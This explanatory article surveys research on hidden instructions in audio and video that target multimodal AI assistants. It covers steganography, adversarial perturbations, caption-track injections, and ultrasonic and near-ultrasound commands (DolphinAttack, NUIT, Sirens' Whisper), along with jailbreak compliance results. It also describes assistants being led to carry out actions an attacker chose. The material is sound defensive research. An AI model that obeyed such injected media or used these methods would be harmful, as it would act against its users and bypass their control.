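# Hidden Instructions in Video and Audio as Attacks on Multimodal AI Models

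## How assistants turn sound and video into input

An attacker can hide a command in an audio or video file so that an AI model follows it but people who play the file notice nothing unusual. The targets are multimodal models, which take in images, sound or video as well as text. Many assistants now run on such models. People ask them to summarise meetings, answer questions about online videos and deal with voice messages, and much of that media comes from someone else.

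Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program that continues a sequence of tokens by predicting the next one. A token is one unit of the model's input, which in text is a word or part of a word. Sound and pictures contain no such units, so other software has to convert them into tokens, or into lists of numbers that can go in the same sequence.

### From a recording to an answer

In the older design, a speech recogniser turns a recording, such as a meeting, into a transcript, and the language model receives only that text. Amazon Alexa, Apple Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode all worked this way, according to *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The transcript keeps the words but loses most other information, such as intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter, music and background noise, and it often doesn't show that several people were speaking. Running separate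 modules one after another also adds delay.

The transcript's one security advantage is that a person or a text filter can check it and find, for example, a strange sentence in the middle of a budget discussion. The older design is still not safe, because the language model receives any command that the recogniser writes down.

The newer design has no transcript in the middle. An encoder, the part of the model that turns sound or pictures into numbers, processes the recording and passes its output to the language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a worked example from a recent Chinese model:

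- The system resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements a second.
- It converts the result into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. Each measurement covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, which makes 100 a second.
- The encoder shortens that sequence sixteenfold. This leaves 6.25 audio tokens a second, each standing for about 160 milliseconds of sound.

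At that rate an hour of speech takes 22,500 tokens. Ten hours, roughly the limit the Qwen Team states, takes 225,000, which fits within the model's maximum input of 256,000 tokens.

Designs differ in how they join the encoder's output to text. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main options for audio-language models, which take in sound directly. Some models use discrete tokens, matching each slice of sound to an entry in a fixed list of sound units that is part of the language model's vocabulary. Others use continuous features, with a small adapter network that maps the encoder's output into the same numerical space as the text. Discrete tokens are more efficient, while continuous features preserve more acoustic detail. Some models combine the two. For instance, *HyperCLOVA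 X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model with an encoder for continuous features and a tokeniser for discrete tokens, each producing 25 units a second.

The extra detail in audio does affect answers. He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices read the same sentence and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether to suggest each speaker for promotion. It favoured 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. If the model had received only a transcript, the voice could not have influenced its answer. The sample is small, though, and Google's Gemini showed almost no gap on the same sentence.

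In another test, more directly relevant to security, they asked models to detect emotion in a workplace setting, where the correct response was to refuse. GPT-4o always refused when it had only a transcript, but when it had the audio, it refused for only 43.1% of 174 clips. The newer design also removes the readable transcript as a step between the audio and the model. A company can still produce a transcript for its records, but a separate process creates it, and it may not match what the encoder passed on.

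### From a video to an answer

Video presents the same conversion problem on a much larger scale. Language models relate each token to the others in the sequence, and doubling the sequence's length roughly quadruples the computation this takes. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models*, calculate that a 90-minute video, at ten frames a second and 1,000 tokens a frame, would come to 54 million tokens. No current system takes in video at that density. Developers discard most of the data in stages.

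The largest cut comes from frame sampling, which selects a small share of the video's frames for the model. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames. Some systems sample at a steady rate, while others use a fixed number of frames whatever the video's length. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) uses 64 frames when testing the open model LLaVA-Video-7B. *Allocation Before Ranking* (2026) gives 12 as the default for Qwen2.5-Omni, an older relative of the Qwen model above. For a ten-minute video, 64 frames is one every 9.4 seconds on average, and 12 frames is one every 50 seconds.

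| Sampling rule | Frames the model receives | One frame about every |
|---|---|---|
| None (original video) | 18,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| One frame a second | 600 | 1 second |
| Fixed budget of 64 | 64 | 9 seconds |
| Fixed budget of 32 | 32 | 19 seconds |
| Fixed budget of 12 | 12 | 50 seconds |

Sampling frames at a steady rate keeps the gaps between them constant, however long the video is. If the number of frames is fixed, the gaps widen as videos get longer, so 32 frames from an hour-long video are nearly two minutes apart.

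Systems also differ in which frames they pick. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into three types. Uniform sampling takes frames at equal intervals. Similarity-based sampling starts with a denser set and removes frames that look alike. Prompt-guided sampling scores candidate frames against the user's question and keeps the most relevant, so the system may use different frames to answer different questions about the same video.

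After sampling, a vision encoder divides each frame into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A projector then maps those numbers into the space that the language model uses for text. In the LLaVA-Video-7B tests, each frame becomes a 13-by-13 grid of 169 tokens, for a total of 10,816 across all 64 frames. If the model uses the soundtrack, a separate audio encoder processes it. The audio can take up more of the input than the frames. *Allocation Before Ranking* reports a median of about 1,460 audio tokens for Qwen2.5-Omni, compared with 864 video tokens.

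Many systems then apply token compression, which drops or merges tokens that seem redundant, such as those representing the same unchanged wall in every frame. *KiToke* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) kept 10% of one model's video tokens and preserved 98.5% of its average accuracy over four benchmarks. With 1% of the tokens, it preserved 89.2%. *One Token per Highly Selective Frame* (2026) compresses each frame to a single token, gradually through the model's layers because an abrupt cut risks discarding critical information.

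Averages like these show that most questions about a video can be answered from a small part of it. They are less informative about any one small detail. Zhu and colleagues found that compression can remove harmful content even when it was present in every sampled frame.

The same paper puts the whole process in a short formula. If S is the set of sampled frames, q the user's question, g the encoding and compression, and h the language model, then:

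answer = h(g(S), q)

The model receives the video only in sampled, encoded and compressed form, which differs from what a person sees when watching the whole file.

### Current figures for one commercial model

Google's Gemini models are among the leading commercial models that accept video. By default, they sample one frame a second, according to *Video understanding*, a Google developer guide that covers models up to Gemini 4 Argon. Each frame uses 66 tokens at the default low resolution or 258 at high resolution, and audio adds 32 tokens a second. With timestamps and other metadata, each second of video uses about 100 tokens by default or about 300 at high resolution, so a ten-minute video uses about 60,000 or 180,000 tokens. A model with room for a million tokens can take up to three hours of video at the default setting or up to one hour at high resolution.

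Google's pages give slightly different token counts, but the differences are too small to matter here. *Media resolution* lists 70 or 280 tokens per frame of video and 25 per second of audio. The same page recommends the high setting for video only when the task involves reading dense text or small details in the frame. How much of a video's small text reaches the model therefore depends partly on a setting the developer chose, often to save money.

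Google's *Audio understanding* gives a maximum of 9.5 hours of audio per request. The system merges stereo or multi-channel recordings into a single channel, and the model can interpret sounds other than speech, such as birdsong or sirens. The consumer app has tighter limits. When Google added audio uploads to it, 9to5Google reported a maximum of 10 minutes of audio and five minutes of video for free users, and three hours of audio and one hour of video for subscribers.

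Sampling at a fixed rate is no longer the only option. On 1 September 2026, Google launched what it calls agentic video understanding. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model searches the video, loads a segment, and decides what to load next. The model can request frames, audio or a transcript, and it can raise the frame rate to inspect a passage more closely. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens.

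Under fixed sampling, a developer who has the file and the settings can work out in advance which frames the model will receive. In the agentic mode, the selection depends on the question and on what the model has already loaded, so two requests about the same file may cover quite different parts of it, and a security check can't rely on a predictable set of frames.

### Why a recording can give orders

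Once the encoders have finished, the system joins everything into one sequence. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the tokens from the media and the user's typed request. Shao and colleagues note that media tokens usually make up more than 80% of the total. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each new token depends on the entire sequence so far. Written out for the i-th token of the answer, with V for the visual input, A for the audio and Q for the text, the quantity is:

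p(yᵢ | V, A, Q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Nothing in this expression marks Q as the request and A as material to work on. Both are conditions on the same prediction.

Older software can enforce the difference between commands and data. If a programmer uses parameterised queries, a database engine will never interpret a customer's input as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent, because inside one "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection can never be fully prevented. Developers can label trusted and untrusted parts of the input and train a model to treat them differently, but this training gives weaker protection than a rule the database engine enforces.

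Sound makes the problem harder because the user in a voice conversation speaks commands and may also play a recording for the assistant to analyse. Chen and colleagues point out that audio can be both instruction and data, sometimes within a single input, so a developer can't simply tell the model to ignore all commands in audio.

An attack that exploits this weakness is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. It is called indirect because the attacker is not the user. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, controls the whole conversation, and has no one to hide the attempt from. An indirect attacker controls only the material, usually can't know what the user will ask, and has to avoid alerting the user. The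 output may also break no safety rule. For example, sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, but it is harmful here because the attacker, not the user, wanted it sent.

Indirect prompt injection is older than video assistants. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated it mainly with text, such as instructions placed in a web page that a search assistant would read. The paper also included a picture that caused the multimodal model LLaVA to misdescribe what it showed. Its authors believed this was the first visual example.

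More recent work shows how much an attacker can achieve without special access. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a fictional provider add instructions only to the content about its own product, then measured how often users approved that product on the assistant's advice. The provider had no access to the users' private information, and the assistant gained no new permissions. In the most affected of three test environments, the approval rate rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points. The users were simulated and the content was text, so the figure doesn't predict how real customers would respond to a doctored video.

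### What the attacker knows, and where strangers' media comes in

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate how small changes to an input will affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Attacks sometimes transfer, meaning that an attack developed with white-box access to one model also works on another whose parameters the attacker has never had.

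Chen and colleagues assume white-box access, which they argue is realistic because many companies publish their audio models or close relatives of them. That assumption is fair for a product with a published relative, but much less secure for a product without one, where the attack has to transfer from a different model. White-box results therefore show that a weakness exists, but they don't by themselves establish that an outsider could exploit it in a given commercial assistant.

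Attackers can more easily find ways to deliver the media, such as online meetings and online video. Services such as Zoom AI Companion and ChatGPT's record mode process sound from every participant, so anyone on the call can add audio to the input. Google's *Video understanding* lets developers pass links to public YouTube videos straight to the model, up to ten in one request, and Google plans to use its agentic mode for the "Ask YouTube" feature on YouTube's pages. In these cases the user at least knows which meeting or video is involved.

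That is not always true of agents, assistants that carry out tasks with some independence. Chen and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to WhatsApp or Slack. Such an agent can fetch media automatically from messages and web pages, so a voice note from a stranger could enter the model's input before the owner plays it. Some agents can also act on what they process. The Qwen model described above can run web searches and call other software without separate approval for each step, and the commercial voice agents that Chen and colleagues studied had tools for sending email and downloading files.

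## What counts as a hidden instruction

A stranger's recording can mislead an assistant in many ways, and not all of them involve a hidden instruction. The term applies when an attack meets four conditions:

- The content sits in the media, meaning the recording, picture or video that the model processes.
- Someone other than the user put it there.
- The model acts on it as an instruction.
- An ordinary viewer or listener does not notice it.

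Each condition excludes attacks that researchers often discuss alongside hidden instructions but that need different defences.

### Attacks that miss one condition

In a backdoor attack, someone interferes with a model's training so that a particular pattern in an input will later trigger a behaviour the attacker chose. The harmful content is therefore in the model rather than the media. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes a model assign whatever label the attacker wants. The square appears in the picture, but a model whose training had not been tampered with would not treat it as a trigger. A defender has to examine the model and where it came from, as well as the pictures.

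If the attacker is the user, the attack is a jailbreak or another form of direct prompting. Requiring an outside attacker excludes much of the published work on audio. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier attacks on audio-language models and found only one by a third party who had access only to the recording. That attack was limited to proof-of-concept cases on two models, and people could hear the changes to the recording.

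An image can also fool a model without containing an instruction. In a well-known example, small changes to a stop sign cause a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Such a system picks from a fixed list of labels, so the attacker only has to change the input enough to switch the label. Chen and colleagues argue that injection is a different problem, because the attacker has to steer an open-ended response while controlling only part of the input.

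Everything in a recording properly affects the answer to some degree, so there has to be a standard for deciding when the model has treated content as an instruction. Wang and colleagues describe indirect injection as content influencing the model beyond the authority it was granted. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a meeting in which someone says the sales figures should go to a client. The summary should include that remark, but if the assistant emails the figures to the client, it has treated the recording as an instruction.

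An injection in plain view, such as a slide in a recorded talk that addresses AI assistants in large print, isn't hidden. It may still succeed, especially if the user asked for a summary to avoid watching the talk. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect prompt injections, defines visibility relative to a specified view. An injection is visible if the user can see it in that view, and hidden if the view omits or conceals it. For video and audio, the sensible view is ordinary playback at normal size and volume. An instruction is then hidden if a person who played the file wouldn't notice it. Whether anyone actually played the file doesn't matter, because otherwise every injection in an unwatched video would count as hidden.

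### Steganography

Some researchers describe hidden instructions as steganography, an older term with a stricter meaning. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) defines it as the art and science of hiding information so that nobody can detect its presence. The paper illustrates this with the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden, Eve, reads everything they send and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Encryption alone doesn't help, because an obviously encrypted letter would give them away. Alice has to send a message that looks innocent but still lets Bob recover the plan.

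In Cachin's model, Alice and Bob share a secret key. Eve knows how the hiding method works and what innocent messages normally look like, but she doesn't have the key. Her task is statistical. She has to decide whether a message came from the distribution of ordinary carriers, P_C, or from the distribution of carriers with something hidden in them, P_S. Cachin measures how far apart these are by their relative entropy:

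D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible carrier x, and the result is in bits. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical, Eve can do no better than guess, and the scheme is perfectly secure. If it is at most a small number ε, Cachin calls the scheme ε-secure. He proves that if Eve never accuses innocent prisoners, she will miss a hidden message in such a scheme with probability at least 2^(−ε).

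A small example gives a sense of the scale. Take one feature of a recording, such as whether a particular measurement is odd or even. Suppose it is odd 50% of the time in ordinary recordings and 60% of the time in recordings with a message. The relative entropy is then:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

If Eve has only that measurement and makes no false accusations, she will miss at least 98% of hidden messages. But relative entropy adds up over independent measurements. A thousand of them give about 29 bits, which lowers the minimum miss rate to about one in 730 million. This accumulation helps steganalysis, the detection of steganography from statistical traces. A long recording contains millions of measurements, although neighbouring ones are far from independent.

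Cachin also uses the standard result that processing data in a fixed way cannot increase relative entropy. Therefore, a detector that examines only a shrunken or compressed copy of a file never has more evidence than one that examines the original.

The measure depends on an accurate description of ordinary carriers. Cachin points out that a properly encrypted message is indistinguishable from random bits, so his definition makes it perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send random bits, though no warden would allow that. Nobody has a complete statistical description of real media such as ordinary home videos.

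Two features of this model matter for assistants. First, it requires better concealment than a hidden instruction needs. A change that no listener can hear can still leave obvious statistical traces, but these are a problem for the attacker only if someone checks for them. Second, the receiver must be able to learn something about the message, so if Bob recovers nothing, Alice has not communicated, however well she concealed the change.

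### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately calculated change to an input that changes a model's output. For a model f, an input x and a change δ, the definition is:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ B

B is the limit on the size of the change, such as the most any pixel may shift. In a targeted attack, the new output must also be one the attacker chose in advance. The limit only approximates what people notice, because a change that is invisible in foliage may be obvious in a clear sky. Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack instead requires the altered recording to sound similar to the original.

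| | Steganography | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What the change carries | A message | Possibly no message at all |
| What the receiving side needs | A decoding rule, usually with a secret key | Only its normal processing |
| Who cooperates with the sender | The receiver | Nobody |
| What counts as success | The receiver recovers the message and the warden suspects nothing | The output changes and the alteration stays within the limit |

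An investigator who has the key can extract a steganographic message and read it. A perturbation may contain no sentence to extract, so to learn what it does, she may have to run the model that the attacker targeted.

*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a study of attacks that extract a system's stored documents, distinguishes two kinds of attack in earlier work on instructions in pictures. Neither kind needs a decoding key. In one, attackers write text into the picture and the model reads it. In the other, they use "image hijacks", adversarial pictures that steer the model's behaviour while it runs.

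### Whether assistants can read steganographic messages

An assistant is unlikely to read a sentence that an attacker has hidden in a photograph with ordinary steganography software. Unlike Bob, it has no key, and its encoder learned to represent what a picture shows, not to detect concealed text.

The message may also be lost before the picture reaches the encoder. A classic form of steganography stores data in the least significant bits of a picture's colour values, which changes each value by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) notes that even minor distortions can make such storage unreliable, and that image hosting platforms commonly resize, crop, compress or re-encode uploads. An assistant's own software often resizes pictures too.

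Hidden content can sometimes be recovered without the secret key or private decoder meant to protect it. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) examined 11 neural networks that hide one picture inside another. A decoder trained independently of them recovered recognisable content, and each network's own decoder revealed, to varying degrees, what the others had hidden. These decoders were all trained to recover hidden pictures, so the result doesn't show that an encoder without such training would recover one by accident, or that a language model would then obey an instruction in it.

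Some published attacks use true steganography but supply the decoder separately. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (2025) hides text in an image and uses the user's own prompt to explain how to recover it, which makes the attack a jailbreak. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) hide text in numerical data, not in media, and a trusted program decodes it before the language model receives it.

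*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) makes the stronger claim that vision-language models "inadvertently extract and execute hidden prompts" during normal image processing. It reports tests on three commercial models and five open ones, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-1.5. The attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time overall, with rates between 14.8% and 18.3% on the commercial models and between 28% and 37% on most of the open ones.

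| Hiding method in Pathade's tests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic least-significant-bit method | 6.3% |
| Least-significant-bit method with selected pixels | 18.9% |
| Changes to the picture's frequency content | 22.7% |
| Neural network | 31.8% |
| The last three combined | 24.3% |

Harmless control prompts produced a false success only 2.1% of the time, which suggests the altered pictures had some effect. The evidence that the models decoded anything is much weaker. The 18.9% method uses a secret key to choose which pixels to change, and nothing in the set-up gives the model that key. The neural network was trained on features of the target models, so its changes work like adversarial perturbations. That training also conflicts with the paper's statement that the attacker needs no knowledge of a model's internal parameters.

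Pathade treats a prompt as extractable if the model's behaviour changes in a way consistent with the prompt, whereas Cachin's definition for the prisoners' problem requires the receiver to gain information about the message itself. A perturbation that contained no message could therefore meet Pathade's definition.

In the robustness tests, the least-significant-bit method still had a success rate of 11.2% after three rounds of compression, added noise and scaling. Such processing should scramble most of the lowest bits, so the remaining effect probably did not come from a readable message stored in them.

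Several other figures in Pathade's paper are hard to reconcile:

- He describes "synergistic effects" from combining the three methods, but the combination did worse than the neural network alone. Its 24.3% is almost exactly the average of the three separate rates.
- In a study with 150 participants, people identified altered pictures 54.2% of the time. The reported 95% confidence interval, 51.4% to 57.0%, excludes the 50% expected from guessing, yet the paper reports no significant difference from chance.
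- Success includes "subtle influence" that only careful analysis would reveal, so the headline rate is not the share of hidden commands that models carried out.
- Plain text placed visibly on the picture succeeded only 8.2% of the time, about a third of the rate for supposedly invisible prompts.

The low rate for visible text is especially strange because these models learn to read text in pictures. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a rate of 64% for one variant of text placed in pictures. The two studies used different tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap raises questions about how Pathade ran or scored the visible-text comparison.

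Pathade's results show at most that small changes to a picture sometimes shift a model's answers. They don't establish that assistants can read steganographic messages. Attacks on assistants that are labeled steganographic are better understood as perturbations, or as faint text if the model can read the words, unless the paper identifies what decodes the message.

### Hard cases

Faint but legible text can be a hidden instruction even though it involves no steganography. *Image-based Prompt Injection* describes a trade-off for the attacker, since blending text into the background makes it harder for people to see but can also make it harder for the model to read. Text that the model reads and people overlook meets all four conditions, even if someone who enlarged the picture could read every word. Whether people overlook it depends on the screen, the surroundings and how long the picture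 is visible, so only a test with people can settle it. Such a test should resemble normal use. The participants in Pathade's study compared altered pictures with the originals, which makes changes easier to spot than they would be for a user who sees only the altered version.

Speech in a language the user doesn't know is harder to classify. The user hears a voice but doesn't recognise that it is giving a command. *The Devil is in the Context* separates whether the user is shown the injected content from whether the instruction can be understood once exposed. On that basis, the speech is exposed to this user but not understandable, and it falls outside the definition of a hidden instruction. The distinction is useful in practice because an ordinary transcript and a translation would reveal the spoken command, but might contain no trace of a perturbation. Either attack could do the same harm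 to a user who relies on the assistant's summary.

An instruction in a caption track that nobody turns on counts as hidden. The track is part of the video file, and the uploader can write anything in it, but normal playback doesn't show it. If the assistant loads the captions as a transcript, it may follow an instruction that the viewer never saw. This attack doesn't require a decoding key or a calculated change to the picture or sound. It is one of the easiest cases to check, because software can extract the captions as plain text and compare them with what people say in the video. If the player shows captions by default, the same text is a visible injection.

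An attacker may also split an instruction across several inputs. *The Devil is in the Context* includes such attacks, in which an agent encounters the pieces together or over successive interactions. Together, the pieces can still meet the four conditions, but someone who checks each file separately may find no complete instruction.

The hardest case is a picture that changes the tone of a model's answers without containing any words. Researchers have made such pictures, which they call self-interpreting images, by adding perturbations. The condition here concerns what the model does, and a model that gives favourable answers because of a perturbation behaves much as if someone had told it to be favourable. A definition that required text would exclude these images.

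Content can affect the tone of a response without carrying a hidden instruction. A cheerful photograph can lead to a cheerful description because the user asked what the photograph shows. The standard from Wang and colleagues, influence beyond the authority granted to the content, helps separate the cases. In their text experiments, the attacker left the facts about the products unchanged and redirected only how the assistant used them in its advice. By the same reasoning, a perturbed chart carries a hidden instruction if it makes an assistant optimistic about a company regardless of what the user asks or what the figures show. If the assistant is optimistic only because the perturbation made it misread a figure, the attack is closer to misclassification. An observer who sees only the assistant's answer may be unable to tell which happened.

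## Commands that microphones pick up and people do not

Researchers were hiding commands in sound before language models could process audio. Their first targets were the speech recognisers in assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Some attacks use sound outside the range of human hearing that still affects a microphone's output. Others use sound within that range that is masked by louder sound or that people mistake for noise.

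### Why a microphone hears more than a person

People hear sound from about 20 hertz (vibrations a second) to about 20 kilohertz (kHz), and a phone's voice hardware is supposed to filter out everything else. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and an amplifier strengthens it. A low-pass filter then removes frequencies above the limit of hearing, and a converter turns the result into numbers.

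If the microphone and amplifier were perfect, their output would be proportional to the incoming sound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model what real ones do by adding a squared term, where s is the incoming sound and A and B depend on the hardware:

output = A·s + B·s²

The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. If tones of 30 kHz and 31 kHz arrive together, s² includes a tone at the difference between them, 1 kHz, which is within the range of speech. People in the room can't hear this tone because it exists only as a voltage in the device. The low-pass filter acts after the tone is created and doesn't remove it, because the filter is designed to let 1 kHz through.

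This attack needs a live microphone. The Qwen system described earlier resamples audio to 16,000 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so any ultrasound in an uploaded file is lost. When a microphone picks up the ultrasound, the command ends up in the recording at ordinary speech frequencies, and someone who plays it back may hear the command even though nobody in the room did. The attack is therefore best hidden from people who are near a listening assistant and never replay what it recorded.

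Speech recognisers can pick up commands that people miss even within the range of human hearing. A typical recogniser cuts speech into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracts the dominant frequencies from each. People also rely on other cues, so if a sound lacks those cues, the software can still recognise words in it while people hear noise. A loud sound can also mask a quieter command close to it in pitch and time, so that people don't hear the command, but it remains in the audio data that the software processes.

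### Attacks on speech recognisers, 2016 to 2023

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played distorted commands through loudspeakers about three metres from two phones running Google's recogniser. With background noise, the phones understood 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of normal ones. Online workers who transcribed the recordings understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the normal ones. Only 22% of the transcriptions captured the distorted wake phrase, which makes an assistant start listening, but 94% captured a distorted command to call the emergency services. Beyond 3.5 metres, the phones didn't identify any speech.

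The same researchers did better with full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. From half a metre away, Sphinx recognised one of their commands 82 times out of 100, while only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands had the right meaning. But that command took 32 hours to compute, was fitted to a particular loudspeaker, and was played with almost no background noise. People could also hear the sound, though most didn't take it for speech.

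DolphinAttack used ultrasound to make the commands inaudible. Zhang and colleagues tested it over the air on 16 device models and seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, and it worked on nearly all of them. The commands started a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. Most of the tests used a special ultrasonic loudspeaker on a bench. The maximum range was between 2 and 175 centimetres and varied widely even between phones with the same assistant. An iPhone 4s took commands from 175 centimetres and an iPhone 5s from 7.5. An Apple Watch recognised a short command every time with office noise but only 30% of the time with street noise.

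Later attacks altered recordings. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that small calculated changes could make DeepSpeech, a neural speech-to-text system, produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. The method also worked on music, and it could make the system transcribe speech as silence. It was a white-box attack, meaning it required access to the model's internals, and it used audio files fed directly to the system. Qin, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily notice the changes in targeted attacks of this kind, and that the attacks failed when the files were played aloud.

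Qin and colleagues used masking to deal with the first problem. Their attack produced the chosen sentence 100% of the time, and a listening study supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. They made only partial progress on the second problem, with changes that survived simulated room distortions. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes a wider limitation, which is that hidden commands often depended on inside knowledge of one recogniser and on specific microphones and speakers.

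*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), described an attack that does not need the special loudspeaker. Human ears are insensitive to sound above about 16 kHz, but ordinary loudspeakers can play up to about 22 kHz. The researchers used this band, known as near-ultrasound, to put commands in an app, a web page or a video that the victim's own equipment would play. Of 17 device models, 16 accepted commands from a loudspeaker on another device, and 10 accepted them from their own loudspeakers.

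These attacks had practical limits as well:

- Devices mute or lower their own speaker after hearing the wake phrase, so a device attacking itself had as little as 0.77 seconds for the rest of the command.
- In the same-device attack, the speaker had to be at 70% to 80% of full volume or higher.
- With noise at the level of a café, a second device recognised the command only 40% of the time.
- Assistants often reply aloud. In the same-device attack, the researchers could silence Siri's reply but not those of Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana.

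### Near-ultrasound and language models

All these attacks delivered short commands or changed a transcript. An assistant built on a language model accepts much longer requests, which are harder to deliver intact. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that near-ultrasound can carry these longer requests too.

In the researchers' standard test, an ordinary loudspeaker played the signal one metre from an iPhone 14 Pro in a quiet room. They used 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark, so this was a test of jailbreaking, although they assumed the attacker was an outsider and not the user. A cloud service transcribed the phone's recording for text-only models, while two audio-language models received the recording itself. Another model then gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the target complied and one for how specific and convincing the harmful content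 was.

| Target model | Input | Best compliance score | Best content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The delivery method also worked well in other conditions. At four metres, Grok-4's compliance score was 0.76, almost the same as at one metre. With background noise from an office, restaurant, park or street, the score stayed between 0.72 and 0.78, and only 2% to 4% of the words were transcribed wrongly. The score was lower with a Redmi phone, at 0.68, while a commercial microphone matched the iPhone. This is a large practical improvement over DolphinAttack, which used bench equipment and often had a very short range.

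The researchers also tested whether people could hear the signal. For each of five kinds of background sound, 32 adults heard one sample with the signal and one without, then tried to match a third to one of the two. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the youngest participant was 21. The DolphinAttack researchers had avoided the band between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear it, so the result may not hold in homes with children.

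### Delivery and obedience

An attacker has to get a sound into the microphone and then get the system to act on it. With older assistants, most of the difficulty was in the first step. The main obstacle was the wake phrase, which Siri accepted only in its owner's voice. Once Siri recognised a command to turn on airplane mode, it carried it out. A language model may understand a request and still refuse it.

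Ling and colleagues' comparisons show that a spoken attack can fail because speech recognition garbles it or because the model refuses it. They sent requests from several older jailbreaking methods through the same audio path. One method, GCG, adds strings of text that make little sense when spoken. Speech recognition often got more than 75% of the words wrong, and most of the target models complied with few or none of the requests, although one open model, Mistral-7B, had a compliance score of up to 0.58. Another method, PAIR, writes fluent prompts, and speech recognition got fewer than 5% of the words wrong. GLM-4-Air still refused most of these prompts, with a compliance score never above 0.22.

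Wording also mattered in a test on Grok-4, where compliance fell from 0.78 to 0.18 when the researchers removed one component of their prompts but kept the same delivery method. Delivering a command almost perfectly through sound therefore gains an attacker little if the model refuses it.

The scores may understate the danger from ordinary requests that break no safety rule, such as sending a message. Ling and colleagues tested only harmful requests, but they argue that their method could deliver ordinary ones too. Success would depend on whether the assistant accepted the injected voice as its user's and on which tools it could use. For the text models, the researchers built the voice pipeline themselves, so the attacks didn't have to get past a finished product's wake phrase or voice check.

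### Sound too low to hear

Inaudible sound can also do damage without containing a command. The benchmark *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (2024) added very low and very high tones to speech to see whether audio-language models would ignore them, as people do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied low frequencies in more detail in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*. They prepared one signal below 20 hertz using only one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and added it unchanged to recordings for six models, including Google's Gemini-3.5-flash and OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini.

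Accuracy on questions about speech, sounds and music fell by 11 to 15 percentage points. The largest drop was in recognising emotions, where StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. On a seven-point audibility scale, 112 listeners rated the altered recordings 1.33 on average and the clean ones 1.17.

This is closer to jamming than to a hidden instruction, because the signal made the models' answers worse without giving them a command to follow. On the question-answering tasks, its effect didn't differ significantly from that of ordinary noise with the same energy, but people barely noticed it, unlike the noise.

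It is uncertain whether anyone could do this in a real room. The researchers simulated the signal reaching the microphone and chose its strength at that point. Small loudspeakers produce such low frequencies poorly, and many devices weaken them in incoming audio. An attacker would need suitable equipment and enough power to overcome both problems.

### What microphones and filters can stop

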